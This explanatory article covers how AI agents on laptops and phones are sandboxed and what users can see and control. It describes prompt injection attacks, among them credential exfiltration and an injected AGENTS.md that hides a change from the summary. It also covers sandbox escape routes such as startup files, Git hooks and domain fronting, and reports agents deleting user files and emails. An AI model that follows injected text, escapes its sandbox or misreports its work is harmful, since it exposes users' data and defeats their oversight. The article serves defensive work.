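# How AI agents are confined on personal devices, and what observers can see and control

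## What it means to confine an agent and watch it

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands or tapping buttons, over many steps. People run agents on their own laptops and phones, which also hold their photographs, saved passwords and open email accounts. Confining an agent means limiting it to chosen files, network addresses or apps, or giving it a separate machine, so that it can work without access to the whole device. Someone still has to check whether the agent did the work well and whether anything went wrong. How much that person can see, and what they can do about it, depends partly on where the limits are enforced.

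### How an agent acts on a device

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of that loop in Codex, the coding agent Bolin works on at OpenAI.

In his example, the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. Software on the laptop combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The model can only send text back. Here its reply includes a tool call, a structured request to run a command that prints the README. The software on the laptop runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends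 the conversation back to the model, which can then request the next step. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram has been added. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out its tool calls and applies the rules on them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for another coding agent, uses the word in much the same way, and a glossary entry distinguishes the two parts: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Agents that operate apps run the same loop with clicks, keystrokes or taps instead of commands. In every version, the model produces text and other software turns it into an action. The harness or the operating system beneath it must therefore enforce any rule that has to hold whatever the model produces.

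### Why the user's own permissions are too broad

When a user starts a harness, the operating system normally gives it the user's permissions, and the commands the harness starts inherit them. The operating system treats a command the model generated exactly like one the user typed. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Without further limits, an agent asked to tidy one folder can also open the user's tax returns, copy the keys that log in to remote servers, or delete all of these files. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with add-ons, have even wider access. Pirch and colleagues describe them working across local files, shell commands, email and calendars, with the credentials for each account.

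*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this position to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of the operating system runs. Taken literally, the comparison is too strong, since an ordinary user account cannot rewrite the operating system. But on a personal device, nearly everything worth stealing or breaking belongs to the user's account.

An agent can misuse that reach by mistake or through prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a file, web page or message and wrongly follows it as an instruction. The user's request, tool outputs and file contents all reach the model as one body of text, and Li and colleagues argue that the model cannot reliably tell them apart. They compare the result to what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that holds one person's authority and ends up using it for somebody else.

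Forbidding an agent to take instructions from what it reads would rule out too much useful behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent summarising an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, as the user would want. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn the tool. The paper distinguishes a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor information about an instruction's source.

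The easiest remedy is to write a rule in the model's instructions, such as to stay in this folder or ignore orders from web pages. Li and colleagues judge that idea by an old standard for security checks, which requires that nothing can get around the check, that the program it guards cannot alter it, and that somebody can verify it. A rule in the prompt fails all three requirements because the model may not follow it, hostile text arrives in the same input and can override it, and nobody can inspect the model well enough to prove what it will do. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an attacker can still get past a check that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests by using one of the 1% it allows.

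This is the case for a boundary, enforced outside the model, between what the confined agent can reach and everything else. The inside is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only what someone has allowed. The outside is the host, meaning the user's own device and operating system. Some boundaries surround single commands, while a virtual machine or a separate user session puts a whole desktop inside. Permissions are often set by an allowlist, which names the permitted files, apps or network addresses, and everything else is refused. IronClaw, one of the agents Pirch and colleagues examined, runs many of its tools this way, with access only to a workspace folder and listed web addresses.

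Putting the check outside the model is not enough. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) in disposable environments and found that the agents checked file paths in one tool but not in another. A write that the file tool blocked succeeded when the agent used a shell command instead. Such a boundary may be worse than an obvious gap, because a user who has seen it block something reasonably concludes that it works.

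### Confinement and least privilege

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. Even if the service can touch only the data the customer gives it, it may still pass that data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot do this. Lampson noted that a customer who gets bad results has evidence for a complaint, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

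Checking what an agent produces is not enough to supervise it, because the agent can produce a perfect diagram for a README even when secret keys have been stolen during the same task.

Lampson first considered total isolation, in which the confined program cannot call any other program, but rejected it as "quite impractical". His list of possible leaks shows why. A service could leave a file for its owner to collect, which is fairly easy to block. But it could also encode a few bits in the bill it sends, or signal by varying its load on the machine while another program measures the slowdown. He called this last kind of channel covert because nobody intended it to carry information, and he said a customer might accept a limit on how much it can carry. An agent's conversation with the model provider is its closest equivalent to the bill. The agent usually cannot work without this channel,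 and in Bolin's example it sends the contents of the README off the device on the second pass through the loop.

He also proposed that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined as well. Current products follow this rule only in part. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for Codex, says that when Codex runs a command such as a version-control tool or a package installer, the tool inherits the sandbox's limits. But Bolin notes that these limits cover only the built-in shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other services through a common protocol) must enforce their own. A user who switches the sandbox on and then installs such an add-on is adding tools that the sandbox does not confine, perhaps without knowing it.

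In Lampson's picture, the customer feared the owner of the service. The user of an agent has to think about strangers as well as the provider, because prompt injection lets the writer of a web page try to direct an agent they don't own.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, two years after Lampson's paper. The principle is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that it also leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege.

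The principle is hard to apply to an agent because its job isn't known until the user types it. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to post a comment on GitLab issue 745 reporting that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different privileges, and by now it has read text that strangers may have written. In practice, people set a boundary for a whole class of jobs and accept that it allows more than any one job needs.

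Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a system should use an allowlist, refusing everything by default except what the list permits. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate, and the user soon complains, but a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

### Who is watching, and what they can do

An observer is anyone who watches the agent. Even the device's user may see only part of its work. Pirch and colleagues point out that the full record includes the tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate reasoning, and that how much of it reaches the user depends on the messaging channel and a verbosity setting. An administrator, at an employer for instance, may set rules for many devices without ever seeing a screen. Security software typically monitors processes, files and network connections but has little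 information about what the user asked for. The provider, by contrast, sees what the user asked for because the harness sends it the growing conversation at every step, although some OpenAI customers have arranged for the company not to retain it. An outside spectator, such as someone following a shared screen, has no permissions on the device.

Research on human oversight mostly concerns organisations. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who look for problems across many tasks, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. They hold that oversight has to be deliberate and done by named people trained for the role. A laptop's owner instructs the agent and is also supposed to check on it, but nobody appoints or trains them to do so.

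An observer may have one or more of visibility, oversight and control. Visibility is what the observer can see of the agent's actions and their effects. Oversight is judging whether those actions are correct and acceptable. Control is the power to pause, redirect, stop or undo the agent's work.

Other writers define control more broadly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes a definition from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that counts the ability to exercise oversight as part of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts monitoring and intervention under the same heading. Ordinary users also disagree about the word. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares online communities that discuss agents, and finds that those concerned with deployment use it to mean limits on what an agent may do, while more social ones mean legitimacy,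 identity and accountability. The narrow sense is more useful on a personal device, because someone who can see what an agent is doing there may easily be unable to judge it or to stop it.

A user who cannot program might ask Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a small tool inherited from a colleague. The user watches every step on screen as the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant files, and reruns the tests, which now pass. But the user cannot tell whether the agent repaired the fault or weakened the tests, so they have visibility without oversight. Requiring approval before each edit would not help much, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, a person may approve an action without enough context to evaluate its consequences.

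A developer may see a background job overwriting the wrong files, understand what is wrong and order the agent to stop it. In their tests of the three coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around the working process rather than the process itself. The harness can then report that the job has stopped while it is still running. The developer has visibility and oversight but lacks control when it is needed. Gaube and colleagues worry most about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, because these create an illusion of control.

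"Observation without control" can describe an agent that may read material but not change it, or a person who may watch an agent but not steer it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated permission to read and permission to write separately, and Codex has a read-only mode in which the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Such an agent cannot damage a folder on its own, but it can still leak the contents if it has any way to send data out, since Lampson's service needed only to read. The spectator at the shared screen and the developer whose stop command did nothing are examples of people who could observe without control. What follows is mainly about people in that position, and about the boundaries that make either arrangement possible.

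## Deciding what the boundary must protect

Before writing an allowlist, the user needs to know what the device holds, how it could be harmed, and which of those harms a boundary can prevent. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a guide to running personal agents from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes sandboxing as a choice between what the user is happy for an agent to access and what they are happy for it to lose. The user needs an inventory of what is on the device to make that choice.

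### What is on the device, and what the job needs

Some files matter because the user cannot replace them, such as photographs or the only draft of a book, and others because nobody else should read them. A tax return may be easy to download again but damaging if a stranger reads it, while most people would rather have a stranger see their holiday photos than lose them. A file limit can therefore set what the agent may read separately from what it may change.

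Credentials need their own entry because anyone who copies one can act as the user from another machine, long after the agent has finished. Examples include SSH keys, which are small files used to log in to remote servers, and API keys, which are strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. Settings and startup files are easy to overlook because they usually hold nothing worth stealing, but a change to one can make the computer run a command every time the user logs in.

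These things are often scattered. *Inside the Codex sandbox*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it confines Codex, mentions configuration files that contain API keys and sit outside the project the agent is working on. Standard folders also mix trivial files with sensitive ones. When Microsoft previewed a separate workspace for agents on Windows, it said agents would typically get access to "known folders", such as Documents and Pictures, or to specific shared folders. Someone who keeps tax records in Documents would do better to share one specific folder.

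The user also has to work out what access the job requires. Feig's *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data* gives the examples of an agent that summarises emails, which needs to read them but not write or delete any, and an agent that files documents, which needs one folder rather than the whole drive.

### Where the harm could come from

Anthropic divides the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks through files, tools or network content, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). A laptop's owner has little reason to misuse an agent on it, but somebody else can trick the owner into doing so.

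*Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a post for a company that sells network controls for agents, reports that Anthropic tried this on one of its own employees. A red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, persuaded the employee to start Claude Code with a prompt the team had written. The prompt told the agent to read the file that holds login details for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, there was no suspicious web page or document for the model to detect. Anthropic concluded that only a limit in the agent's environment would have prevented the theft, since a network block stops the transfer whoever asked for it.

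Anthropic treats risk as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. Training the model makes failures less likely, while containment limits the damage when one happens. The distinction matters because attackers can keep trying. In a prompt injection test that nate cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had a hundred attempts and could adapt them. Willison (2026) warns in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that smaller and cheaper models make more mistakes and are more likely to follow injected instructions.

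### Mistaken deletion and changes that persist

To protect against mistaken deletion, the boundary must limit which files an agent can change, because an agent can empty a disk without a network connection. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports the loss of a home directory, the folder that holds nearly all of a user's files. A rule that allowed changes only in a test folder would have confined the loss to that folder. Users can't count on stepping in to stop a deletion, because it can happen too quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a case in which Claude Code allegedly removed more than 450 files a second.

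A file limit also prevents many changes that would outlast the task. For example, prompt injection could lead an agent to add a line to a startup file so that an attacker's program runs at every login. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from its AI red team, therefore includes a block on writing outside the workspace (the folder the agent is working in) among its mandatory controls.

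The same guidance calls for blocking changes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace, because some of them start programs that run outside the sandbox. For example, Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, can automatically run scripts called hooks when the developer saves a new version. An agent that can edit a hook can make a command run later with the developer's full permissions. According to OpenAI, Codex's standard setting for projects lets the agent edit the source code but keeps the folders that hold Git's hooks and Codex's own settings read-only.

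### Theft, and why either limit fails alone

To steal a file, the agent has to read it and then send it somewhere, so in principle blocking either step is enough. Codex relies mainly on blocking the second. By default its commands can read most of what the user can read, but have no network access. OpenAI says that limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary jobs, because programming tools depend on libraries and settings from all over the computer. NVIDIA likewise treats network controls as mandatory and only recommends limits on reading outside the workspace.

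This is a reasonable compromise for programming, but it leaves the keys readable, so their safety depends on the network limit alone. It also doesn't keep files from the model's provider, which receives the output of each command. If a command with no network access prints a tax return, the return still leaves the laptop and reaches the provider. Only a limit on reading prevents that, and an agent sorting photographs doesn't need to read tax returns.

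Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that effective sandboxing needs both file and network limits. Without a network limit, a compromised agent could send SSH keys to an attacker. Without a file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Suppose an agent has no network access but can write anywhere in the user's account. It adds a command to a startup file, which the sandbox allows because the agent has made no connection. At the next login, the operating system runs that command outside the sandbox, with the user's normal network access, and the command uploads the keys. The network limit worked as designed, but the agent got around it by changing a file.

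A network limit is necessary even with a strict file limit. The file limit stops the agent from reading, and therefore sending, the keys and other data the job does not require. But the agent has to read whatever it is working on, and with an open network it can send that anywhere. It can also download harmful programs.

Prompt injection is the main reason to have both limits, because the attacker chooses which harm to attempt and will look for whichever limit is missing. The limits restrict what the model can do after it follows hostile text, but they don't stop it from following that text. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated". That is too strong, because the agent can still damage the files it has permission to change. InfoQ also reports that Anthropic later examined failures along network paths that Anthropic itself had permitted.

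An agent is dangerous when it combines three elements, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a design for a Linux sandbox, suggests dividing a task into stages to keep these elements apart. One stage could read untrusted pages with no network access, while another could use the network without seeing those pages. But many ordinary steps need all three elements, and a single sandbox around such a step cannot separate them.

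### Malicious packages

Developers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public collections called registries. Installing a package can run a script from the package's author, so an agent that installs one may be running a stranger's program on the user's laptop. Protecting the user requires both the file limit, which keeps the script away from keys and startup files, and the network limit, which stops it from uploading what it can read.

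Wang and Zheng point out that installing a package requires access to the network and permission to write to the folder where packages are stored, but the tests that follow should run without either. A fixed boundary would have to allow both throughout, so they propose withdrawing the extra permissions when the tests begin.

A package can also attack through the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack in which the red team built a malicious library that checked whether it was running inside Codex. If so, it wrote an AGENTS.md file, which Codex treats as trusted instructions about the project. The instructions were for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. The agent had no internet access, and it made the harmful edits inside the project, where it was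 supposed to be working.

OpenAI replied that this added little to the existing risk of a compromised package, which can already run code. That is a fair answer about damage to the program. But the instructions also tampered with the summary a developer would use to check the agent's work, so the developer would have been less likely to notice the delay.

### Sorting a photo folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the Pictures folder on a laptop into subfolders by year. The laptop also has tax records in Documents and SSH keys in a hidden folder. In a similar example, OpenAI suggests letting commands read and change files in Pictures while blocking network access. In the table, those settings apply, and the agent also may not read the user's personal files anywhere else.

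| Asset | Threat | Limit that stops it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos in the folder | The agent deletes or overwrites some of them while sorting | None, because sorting requires permission to change the folder | Every photo in it, unless the user has a separate backup |
| Photos in the folder | Hidden instructions in a file tell the agent to send photos to a stranger | Network limit | Any photo the agent opens for the model to look at, which goes to the model's provider |
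| Online copy of the photos | Syncing software repeats the agent's deletions | None, because the syncing software runs outside the sandbox | The online copy, once any recovery period ends |
| Tax records | The agent moves or deletes them by mistake | File limit on changes | Photographs of tax papers that the user left in Pictures |
| Tax records | An injected agent reads them and sends them out | File limit on reading, with the network limit as a second barrier | The same photographs, which the agent may open and pass to the provider |
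| Login keys | A script copies them for use on another machine | File limit on reading, with the network limit as a second barrier | Any key that the user stored in Pictures or gave the agent for the job |
| Startup files and settings | The agent adds a command that runs after the task | File limit on changes | Scripts that the agent leaves among the photos, if the user runs them later |
| The rest of the laptop | A photo-sorting package contains malicious code | Both limits | The photos, if the user opens the network to download the package |

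The limits protect the tax records and keys well because the job does not involve them. They give the least protection to the photographs, which the user probably cares about most.

### Harm inside the boundary

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, described this kind of loss in a February 2026 post. He had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of her photographs while trying to rename things. In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent wrote that its script had run a delete command on the existing "photos" directory instead of a separate, empty folder.

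NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent deleted more than 15,000 photographs. It deleted them from the command line, so they did not go to the trash. iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already copied the new folder arrangement, and Davidov's wife had no local backup. He could start restoring the files only because Apple keeps deleted files for 30 days. The account is Davidov's own, but the mistake it describes is plausible.

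If the photographs were on the desktop, as the story suggests, confining the agent to the desktop would not have saved them. The same applies to the law professor in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, who also lost a year of lecture notes. An agent can't renumber a document without permission to change it. The user can give the agent access to a smaller area, or give it a copy and keep the original outside that area.

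The same problem arises with online accounts. Feig recounts how Meta's Director of AI and Safety Alignment asked an OpenClaw agent to clean up her inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it deleted hundreds of emails while she tried to shut it down from another device. She had given the agent access to the account, and limits on files or network addresses cannot separate the emails she wanted to delete from the ones she wanted to keep. Read-only access would have prevented the loss, but the agent could not then have cleaned up the inbox.

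Some sandboxes keep account keys outside and add them to each request after it leaves the sandbox. Willison's tools and Anthropic's web version of Claude Code both do this. The agent then cannot copy the key and a thief cannot use it elsewhere, but the agent can still request anything the key permits. Anthropic's 2025 post describes a tighter limit for Git, a checkpoint that inspects each request and lets the agent send changes only to the branch, or line of work, that the user has configured. Somebody has to write such a rule for each service, and a rule for which branch an agent may change is much easier to write than one for which emails it may delete.

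Data can also leave through an address on the allowlist. Relaying Anthropic's account, nate describes a failure involving Cowork, whose network limit allowed traffic to api.anthropic.com, an address for Anthropic's own services. Many customers share an address like this. If hostile text gives the agent a stranger's API key, the agent could upload the user's files to the stranger's account, and a check on the address alone would allow the upload. Wang and Zheng warn of a similar risk with OpenAI's address and suggest rules that also specify the kind of request and the part of the site it may reach.

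Email is harder still, because its purpose is to send material to other people. Thoughtworks calls it the standard example of the lethal trifecta, since an email account holds private information, receives messages from strangers and can send data out. A user who lets an agent read and write email puts all three inside the boundary.

### Output that runs later

The sandbox confines the agent's commands while they run, but the files they leave behind can cause harm afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that formats code. Many projects keep their own copy of it in a folder called node_modules. Codex has permission to change the project, so it could insert malicious code into that copy. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, as many do, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions.

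The agent breaks no file or network rule in this example. Git can list the files that have changed since the last saved version, but developers usually tell it to ignore node_modules because the folder is large and easy to download again. Even a developer who checks the list after every session could therefore miss the altered package. To address this, OpenAI combines the sandbox with training that makes the model less likely to misuse its access. That is sensible, but part of the protection again depends on how the model behaves.

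*Workspace trust*, Docker's documentation for its sandboxes, gives the user more responsibility. Docker tells users to treat files an agent has changed like a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) from an untrusted contributor, and to review them before running anything. By default, the agent works directly on the user's copy of the project, so changes appear on the host immediately. Files that run without the user deliberately starting them need the most attention. They include build files, which run during installation, and editor settings that can start a task when the user opens the project. They also include Git hooks, because Docker's sandbox, unlike Codex's, lets the agent change them by default.

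Docker warns that Git's usual display of changes does not include hooks, so users have to check the hooks folder separately. Docker also lets the agent work on a separate branch, which makes the changes easier to compare, but it says this is a convenience and not a security boundary, because the agent can still reach the whole project.

The advice is sound but hard to follow. An untrusted contributor normally submits a limited set of changes that the reviewer can see in full, while an agent may have changed thousands of files, including some that Git ignores. Deleting the package folder and downloading everything again is often easier than inspecting it, provided the agent has not also altered the list of what to download. A user who cannot read code has no good way to follow the advice. If an agent sorts their photographs and leaves a script in the folder for sorting next year's, their safest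 option is not to run it outside the sandbox.

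## Restricting commands to chosen files and network addresses

The lightest form of confinement runs the agent's commands on the user's own system, with the real project and installed programs, while the operating system blocks any action outside the rules. Makers of coding agents often choose it because the alternatives are slower or interfere with the agent's work. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they took too long to start and used too much memory. It rejected containers, which give a program its own set of files but share the core of an operating system, because they would have limited the agent to programs built for Linux.

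### One command, from request to refusal

Suppose the agent sorting the Pictures folder has written a script, and the model requests the command `python3 sort.py`. The harness first applies its own policy, which determines whether the command may run and whether the user must approve it. It then converts the file and network rules into a form the operating system can enforce, and starts the command with reduced permissions.

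From then on, the kernel (the core of the operating system) does the checking. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or make a network connection. When the script makes a call to create a folder called 2019 inside Pictures, the rules permit it and the kernel creates the folder. If the script then tries to add a line to a startup file, the kernel returns an error, which the harness sends back to the model with the rest of the output.

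The script may also start other programs, such as one that reads the date from each photograph. These child processes inherit the script's limits, and so does anything they start. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs command shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else the agent decides it needs, so Codex needs limits that child processes inherit. A harness that only read the text of each command could not provide the same protection, because `python3 sort.py` looks the same whatever the script contains.

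The agent also needs information about why a command failed. Haugland reports that Cursor's agent kept retrying refused commands without asking for different permissions. Cursor changed the harness to show the agent which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for more access. The agent then recovered from refusals much better in Cursor's internal tests, though Haugland gives no figure.

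When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to run it again outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's guide *Sandboxing*. The request goes through the normal permission process, and if the user agrees, the command runs without the sandbox's limits. A hostile script could fail on purpose to trigger such a request. Users can disable these retries.

The user may not be asked to approve actions inside the boundary. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands can change files without the user's approval, even when the file-editing tool would have required it. This is partly why sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use, and it means the user is mainly asked about attempts to leave the boundary.

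### Seatbelt on macOS

Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS. The harness writes a list of rules, called a profile, and starts the command under it. A rule can, for example, block changes to any Git hooks folder. Cursor generates the profile while the agent is running, using the project's settings and any set by an administrator.

Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Haugland notes that important programs such as Chrome still use it. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for the Mac App Store, did not suit Cursor because Cursor would have had to sign every program the agent might run. A program that the agent had written or altered could then have inherited the trust that macOS gives to Cursor.

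### Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Linux has several features that developers must combine to restrict a command. Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. A program called bubblewrap uses them to give the command a view of the disk in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. It can also put the command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside.

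Landlock limits which paths a process may read or change, without altering its view of the disk. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so it can block the calls that open network connections. But it can't easily filter them by file, so enforcing file rules requires one of the other features.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) described Codex as using Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions*, the guide to Codex's newer rule system, listed bubblewrap and seccomp as the main method and Landlock as a fallback. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, while Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly.

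The same rule can protect fewer files on Linux than on macOS. Anthropic gives the example of its sandbox runtime, a separate tool that can confine a whole program. On macOS, the runtime checks its list of protected files whenever a program tries to write, so the list covers files created during the session. On Linux, it builds the list once, at launch. If the agent then downloads another project, the runtime does not protect the Git hooks inside it, and an altered hook could later run outside the sandbox.

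### Restricted tokens and separate accounts on Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, there was no Windows sandbox. Users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without restrictions. He considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer confines an app that can declare in advance what it needs. A coding agent can't do that, because it may run almost any program.
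- Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine. The user's project and tools would be outside it, and Windows Home does not include it.
- Integrity levels stop a process marked "low" from changing files with a higher mark. The agent could run at the low level and the project could be marked low too, but every other low-level process on the computer could then change the project.

Wiesen's first design ran commands under the user's account but with a write-restricted token. A token is the record Windows attaches to a process to show whose permissions it has. With this kind of token, Windows allows a change only if both the user and at least one identity on a special list have permission to make it. Wiesen created an identity just for the sandbox, put it on the list and gave it permission to change the project folder. Git's folder and Codex's settings remained read-only.

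This worked for files, but the network limit was weak, and Wiesen calls it "advisory". The design used environment variables, settings that programs read when they start, to send web traffic to a dead address. Programs that used these settings failed to connect, as intended, but any program could ignore them and open its own connection.

Windows Firewall could enforce a network block, but it couldn't limit a rule to processes with the restricted token. A rule blocking Python, for instance, would also have blocked it when the user ran it.

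The final design therefore runs commands under separate Windows accounts that Codex creates. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one account, and commands that have network access run under a second account. Setup requires administrator permission. OpenAI still offers the version that doesn't require it as a fallback, but with weaker network isolation, so two people using Codex on Windows may have quite different protection.

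Both versions also run the agent's commands on a private desktop by default, where they can't read the clipboard or send keystrokes to the user's apps (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*). The separate accounts may also help administrators, because monitoring software can use the account name to tell the agent's commands from the user's.

Cursor takes a simpler approach on Windows and runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. Claude Code's command sandbox also requires WSL2 on Windows.

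### How a proxy enforces a network allowlist

Blocking all network access is simple, but many jobs need to reach a few addresses. A proxy, a program that passes network traffic on, can limit access to those addresses. The operating system blocks direct connections from the sandbox and leaves open one local channel to the proxy, which runs outside it. When a command needs to download a package, it sends the proxy the site's name, and the proxy checks the name against the allowlist and makes or refuses the connection. In Claude Code, a request for a new site normally prompts the user, who can refuse it, allow it once or allow the site permanently.

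The sandbox has to block direct connections as well as redirect traffic to a proxy. Wiesen's first Windows design only redirected traffic, so a program could bypass the proxy. The proxy also has to run outside the sandbox, or the commands it controls might be able to alter it.

Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the site's name and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could use domain fronting, in which it gives the proxy the name of a permitted site and then, inside the encrypted connection, asks for another site on the same hosting service. Because the traffic stays encrypted, an observer reading a log from this proxy could see which sites the agent contacted but not what it sent to them. Organisations can install their own proxy to decrypt, inspect and log the traffic, but anyone who can read that log could then see any passwords and private messages the traffic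 contained.

Codex uses similar allowlists. The rule `*.example.com` permits every subdomain, but a rule blocking a particular subdomain takes precedence. Codex also blocks connections to the user's own machine and private network by default. But if a user turns on network access without listing any sites, commands get full network access. OpenAI says the rules control where traffic can go but do not guarantee that a permitted site is trustworthy.

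Sandboxes also need restrictions on local sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Docker, for example, accepts commands through a local socket. According to Anthropic, letting the sandbox use that socket would effectively give it access to the host.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has applied the checkpoint idea to more of the agent's actions. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a preview version for Macs in which Seatbelt limits the agent to four ways out: shell commands, Python code, add-on tools and network traffic. All four write to a shared history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a customer's file, whichever tool it used.

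However, the history does not include files that the user has granted to the agent directly, because only the operating system checks access to those. A user who wants a record of every file the agent opens has to route access through the checkpoints, which require more code than a direct grant. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the extra code creates more opportunities for bugs, and that a bug could let the agent bypass the rules.

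### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

The table compares the two command sandboxes as their makers' 2026 documentation describes them.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Automatically, with the default permissions | The user turns it on with `/sandbox` |
| What commands may read | Most files the user can read | The whole computer, except certain folders |
| What commands may change | The project and temporary folders, but not Git's folder or Codex's settings | The folder where the user started Claude Code, and its subfolders |
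| Network | Closed | A prompt for each new site |
| If the sandbox can't enforce the rules | Codex refuses to run the command | If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it |
| What the limits do not cover | Connected apps, MCP servers, browser and screen control, and commands the user has approved to run outside | Built-in file tools, MCP servers, hooks and screen control |

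A Claude Code user is more likely to wrongly believe that a sandbox is working. On Linux, the user first has to install bubblewrap and another program. Recent versions of Ubuntu also stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs unless the user adds an exception. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning, which the user may miss, and runs commands without a sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true turns the warning into an error.

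Claude Code can read a file with a shell command or with its built-in Read tool, but the operating system's limits apply only to the command. The Read tool follows Claude Code's own permission rules. Anthropic therefore says that the command sandbox is not enough for unattended work. The company's sandbox runtime can confine all of Claude Code, including file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

A sandbox around the whole program has to let Claude Code write to its own settings folders. An agent could use that access to add a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. The user has to separately block changes to the sensitive files in those folders.

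### Why most of the disk stays readable

Codex leaves most files readable so that ordinary programming tools keep working. On Windows, one account normally can't read another's personal folder, so the new sandbox accounts began with less access than the user. Wiesen explains that OpenAI's setup program therefore grants them permission to read the user's folder, the Windows folder and the folders where programs are installed.

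The drawback is that allowing access to even one site exposes all of those files. Suppose a user allows one site so that the agent can download a package. The agent can now send that site anything it can read, which is most of the disk, including login keys that have nothing to do with the task.

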